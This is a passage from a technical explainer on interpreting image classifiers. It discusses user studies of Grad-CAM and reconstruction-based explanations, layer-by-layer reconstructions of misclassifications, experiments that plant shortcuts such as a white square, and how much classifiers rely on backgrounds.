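Giulivi and colleagues also tested whether people could use the visualizations to guess the classifier's predictions. The 98 participants were graduate students in subjects related to machine learning. Each survey contained 30 photographs, each next to an explanation. The classifier had labelled 16 correctly and 14 incorrectly, but the participants did not know which. For each photograph, they chose between the predicted class, three other classes and "I just can't tell". The other classes were objects in the photograph, or random classes if it contained too few objects.

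| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses, classifier wrong | Correct guesses, classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Perception Visualization | 40 | 35.0% | 75.5% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but they nearly cancel out. Over all 30 photographs, participants were correct about 55% of the time with Grad-CAM and 57% with Perception Visualization.

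Choosing at random among the four classes would be correct 25% of the time. The Grad-CAM group scored far below this when the classifier was wrong, probably because most participants named an object they could see. That strategy always fails on these 14 photographs, because Giulivi and colleagues selected only errors in which the classifier predicted an object that wasn't in the photograph.

Confusing pictures could raise this score by making people guess. Suppose participants guess at random on a share q of the questions and otherwise name what they see. They would then be right on 1 − 0.75q of the correctly classified photographs and 0.25q of the misclassified ones. The 75.5% in the table implies that q is about 0.33, which would give a score of only 8% on the misclassified photographs. The reconstructions must therefore have conveyed something about the classifier's errors.

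The reconstructions may only have shown participants that something was wrong. If a photograph contains one of the four classes offered, a participant who rules out that class and picks one of the other three at random will be right 33% of the time, close to the observed 35.0%. An odd-looking reconstruction might be enough to prompt this. The study cannot establish whether participants recognised the predicted class or just noticed the error.

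The unequal group sizes are another weakness. The website assigned people to the two surveys in turn, so the groups should have been about the same size. Giulivi and colleagues don't know how many people gave up, but they believe more did so in the Perception Visualization survey, perhaps because of the poor picture quality. The 40 who finished may have been the ones who found the pictures easiest to interpret. If another 18 people had finished and scored only 8.3% on the errors, the group's average would have been about 27%, still well above the Grad-CAM group's, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

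A developer investigating an error already knows what the classifier predicted, so being able to guess the prediction matters less than being able to find the cause. The study did not measure the ability to find the cause. Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing both explanations together.

Schneider and Vlachos ran a user study of ClaDec, which compares a classifier's reconstructions with those of a reference autoencoder. The 59 participants, 49 of whom did not know what deep learning was, each compared five Fashion-MNIST pictures with reconstructions from the second-to-last layer of VGG-11 and described what the AI had preserved or changed. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, 40% a specific feature, 29% colour or grey tone and 24% pattern or texture. Most comments on shape were that it had been preserved.

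Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers valid, meaning that the answers described clearly visible differences. The instructions mentioned shape, texture and grey tones, which may have encouraged people to name them. Participants did not see the reference reconstructions or guess any predictions. The study therefore shows that people without technical knowledge can describe how a reconstruction differs from the original, but not that they can work out why a classifier made a mistake.

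In about 2% of the answers, participants noted that the reconstruction looked like a different class. One participant thought a sweater had become a shirt because its zipper and patterns were gone.

### Pictures that drift towards another class

Reconstructions from successive layers can suggest where a misclassification begins. In one of ClaDec's examples, ResNet-10 classified a handwritten 9 as a 7. The reconstruction from the third-to-last layer still looked like a 9, but its loop was not quite closed. The gap was wider at the next layer, and the last layer's reconstruction showed a 7. That final picture adds little, because a decoder given high scores for 7 will draw a 7. The gap is more useful because it suggests testing whether closing the loop in the original picture would change the label to 9.

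ResNet-10 also misclassified a CIFAR-100 picture of a Black girl with fluffy hair. In the reconstructions, her hair changed to a more common style between the fourth- and third-to-last layers, and her skin became lighter at the second-to-last layer. The reconstruction from the last layer showed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use less common features such as fluffy hair to identify the person.

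The change could also come from the decoder's training data. Schneider and Vlachos note that the new hairstyle was more common in the training pictures. If the features no longer determine the girl's skin colour, a decoder trained with squared error outputs the average colour for similar pictures. If 90% of the people in those pictures have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 10% have 0.3, the decoder outputs 0.75, even though nothing in the features indicates light skin.

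The reference autoencoder can't settle the question, because its decoder has less missing information to fill in. Settling it requires keeping the classifier fixed and training a new decoder on pictures in which skin colour and hairstyle are balanced and unrelated to anything else. In the example, a decoder that receives no information about skin colour would now output 0.55 instead of 0.75. If the features record dark skin in a form the decoder can use, the output should be about 0.3. If the new decoder still draws light skin, the features probably resemble those the classifier computes for lighter-skinned people.

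The opposite control changes the classifier but keeps the decoder's design and training pictures the same. Neukirch and colleagues did this with three classifiers and attribute the differences between the reconstructions mainly to the features. Neither control would show that the hair or skin caused the wrong label. Showing this requires editing them in the original photograph and measuring the logits.

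### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. The best-known example is the copyright tag in the lower left corner of roughly a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC (*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, 2020). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an older type of classifier that relied on this tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and adding the tag to another picture made it predict "horse". A neural network trained for the same task seemed to respond to the horses themselves.

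We can test whether reconstructions reveal shortcuts by planting a known shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class. They did not test reconstructions, but their design is easy to adapt. The procedure below adapts it to the two songbirds, using invented numbers.

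1. Plant the mark. Add a small white square to 90% of the grosbeak training photographs and train a classifier on them. Train a second classifier of the same design on photographs in which the square is equally common in both species. The square must lie where cropping won't remove it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) considers timestamps near the edges of ImageNet photographs unlikely shortcuts for this reason, whereas VGG-16 does use Chinese characters near the centre to recognise cartons.
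2. Confirm that the first classifier relies on the square. Adebayo and colleagues use a spurious score for this. Take photographs that the classifier does not label as grosbeaks, add the square, and record the share that it now labels as grosbeaks. They call a model spurious if its score exceeds 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1 for every mark and class.
3. Check that the features retain the square. Train a decoder for each classifier on photographs in which half of each species carry the square, so that the decoder can't infer it from the bird. The features retain the square if the decoder draws it for marked test photographs but not for unmarked copies of them.
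4. Remove the square and measure the margin between the two species. Because the square was planted, the unaltered photograph is available and there is no need to fill a hole.
5. Add the square to buntings, and add a white triangle of the same area to copies of the same photographs. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, measures reliance as the error after a misleading edit minus the error after a matched control edit. If the classifier mislabels 88% of the buntings with a square and 6% of those with a triangle, its reliance is 82 percentage points.

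The second classifier may well retain the square too, since classifiers keep a lot of information that their labels do not require. Both decoders would then draw the square, and only the last two steps would show which classifier uses it. Saliency maps have a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that they often highlighted the planted tag even in models that did not rely on it.

Varying how often the square appears in training would also be useful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a three-class subset of CIFAR-10 and found that classifiers mistook more patched ships for dogs as the patch became more common in training. Comparing several such classifiers could show whether the decoder draws the square even when the square is too rare to affect the predictions.

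The person inspecting the reconstructions should not know what the mark is. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants were not warned about possible shortcuts, the median answer for classifiers with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation. It fell to 2 only when participants were warned and the explanation came from a method that tests for a concept named in advance. Reconstructions might do better because a white square is easy to see in them, but this has not been tested.

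### Shortcuts found with generated pictures

No published study seems to have found a previously unknown shortcut just by comparing photographs with reconstructions from a classifier's features. Researchers found the copyright tag with heat maps, and the closest cases use generated pictures in other ways.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a different position for each class of four small image datasets. Accuracy was almost perfect on test images with the patch and much lower without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. They then trained a generator to produce images typical of each classifier's training data. Artefacts of the patch dominated the images from transformers, while those from convolutional networks contained more recognisable objects. These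 images agree with the accuracy results, but Suhail and Sethi already knew to look for the patch, and the generator works from the classifier as a whole, so its images don't show what the features retain from any one photograph.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found a new shortcut in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They trained a diffusion decoder on the features of CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and text. They then changed a photograph's features z to z + δv and decoded the result. Here v is one of 6,144 directions from an existing dictionary, each meant to represent one visual property, and δ is the size of the change. A direction scores a point if the classifier under study gives the decoded picture a different label and if encoding that picture again confirms that the property changed as intended.

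For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the directions for rail tracks and graffiti ranked second and third. Only graffiti was a known shortcut. The decoded pictures showed that the rail-track direction was misnamed and actually represented a view along receding rails, often with no car at all. The classifier labelled these empty tracks as a freight car.

Bender and colleagues tested the method with a planted shortcut, selecting training photographs so that water jets helped distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The method ranked the water jet first. A simple approximation of the classifier predicted that 444 edits along this direction would change the label. Of these, 109 did so after decoding, and 92 also passed the second check. Another direction's count fell from 309 to 4, so skipping the decoder would have given a misleading ranking. When they retrained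 the classifier on edited pictures, its accuracy on photographs without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, which suggests that it had relied on the jet.

The evidence about the tracks is weaker. Many of the edits rearranged the whole scene, so something other than the tracks may have changed the label. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier mislabelled only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. The classifier also used features from DINOv3, not CLIP, so the decoded pictures can't show what its features retain.

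*TExplain* (2023) uses a language model to decode features into words instead of images. For pictures of fish, the words often included "man", probably because many training photographs show fishermen with their catch. But the language model may also have learned to associate fish with fishermen, so, as with image reconstructions, some of the output may come from the decoder's prior rather than the features.

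*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) checks suspected shortcuts using real, unedited photographs that show the suspected cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers still assigned these photographs to the object's class. For the grosbeak, one could photograph the same leaves without a bird.

### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

Backgrounds are the most commonly suspected shortcut, and recent evidence shows that their effect varies greatly from one object to another. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the same objects on plain grey, in percentage points, averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers.

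| Object | Least harmful background | Most harmful background |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Clouds, −4.2 | Building, −51.3 |
| Cat | Concrete wall, −2.0 | Grass, −23.9 |
| Truck | Sky, −0.5 | Sea, −21.4 |
| Horse | Tree, −0.8 | Concrete wall, −14.5 |
| Dog | Snow or sea, +0.4 | Building, −2.1 |

Li used these 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning a different background to each object, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. To rule out effects of the pasting, Li kept only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. These classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with the hardest one. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

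Sensitivity to the background seems to depend more on the object than on the classifier. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found that mostly the same classes were sensitive in each version. There were exceptions, including one class whose accuracy fell by 80% in one version and 20% in another.

Classifiers that work by reconstruction may be especially vulnerable to shortcuts. A diffusion classifier tries to remove noise from a picture using a description of each class in turn, and chooses the class with the smallest error. The background often covers most of the pixels, so it can dominate the total error. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), removing the background lowered a diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.3%, while a conventional baseline's accuracy stayed about the same, at 97.1%.

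If accuracy falls when airplanes appear against buildings instead of clouds, the classifier may be using the building as evidence for another class, or the airplane may be harder to make out against windows and walls. Reconstructions could help separate these explanations. If the airplane's outline is missing when the background is a building but present when it is clouds, the classifier may have failed to encode the airplane clearly. If the outline is equally clear in both, the building itself is more likely to have changed the label. One could test this by altering the building while leaving the airplane and the contrast along its edges unchanged.
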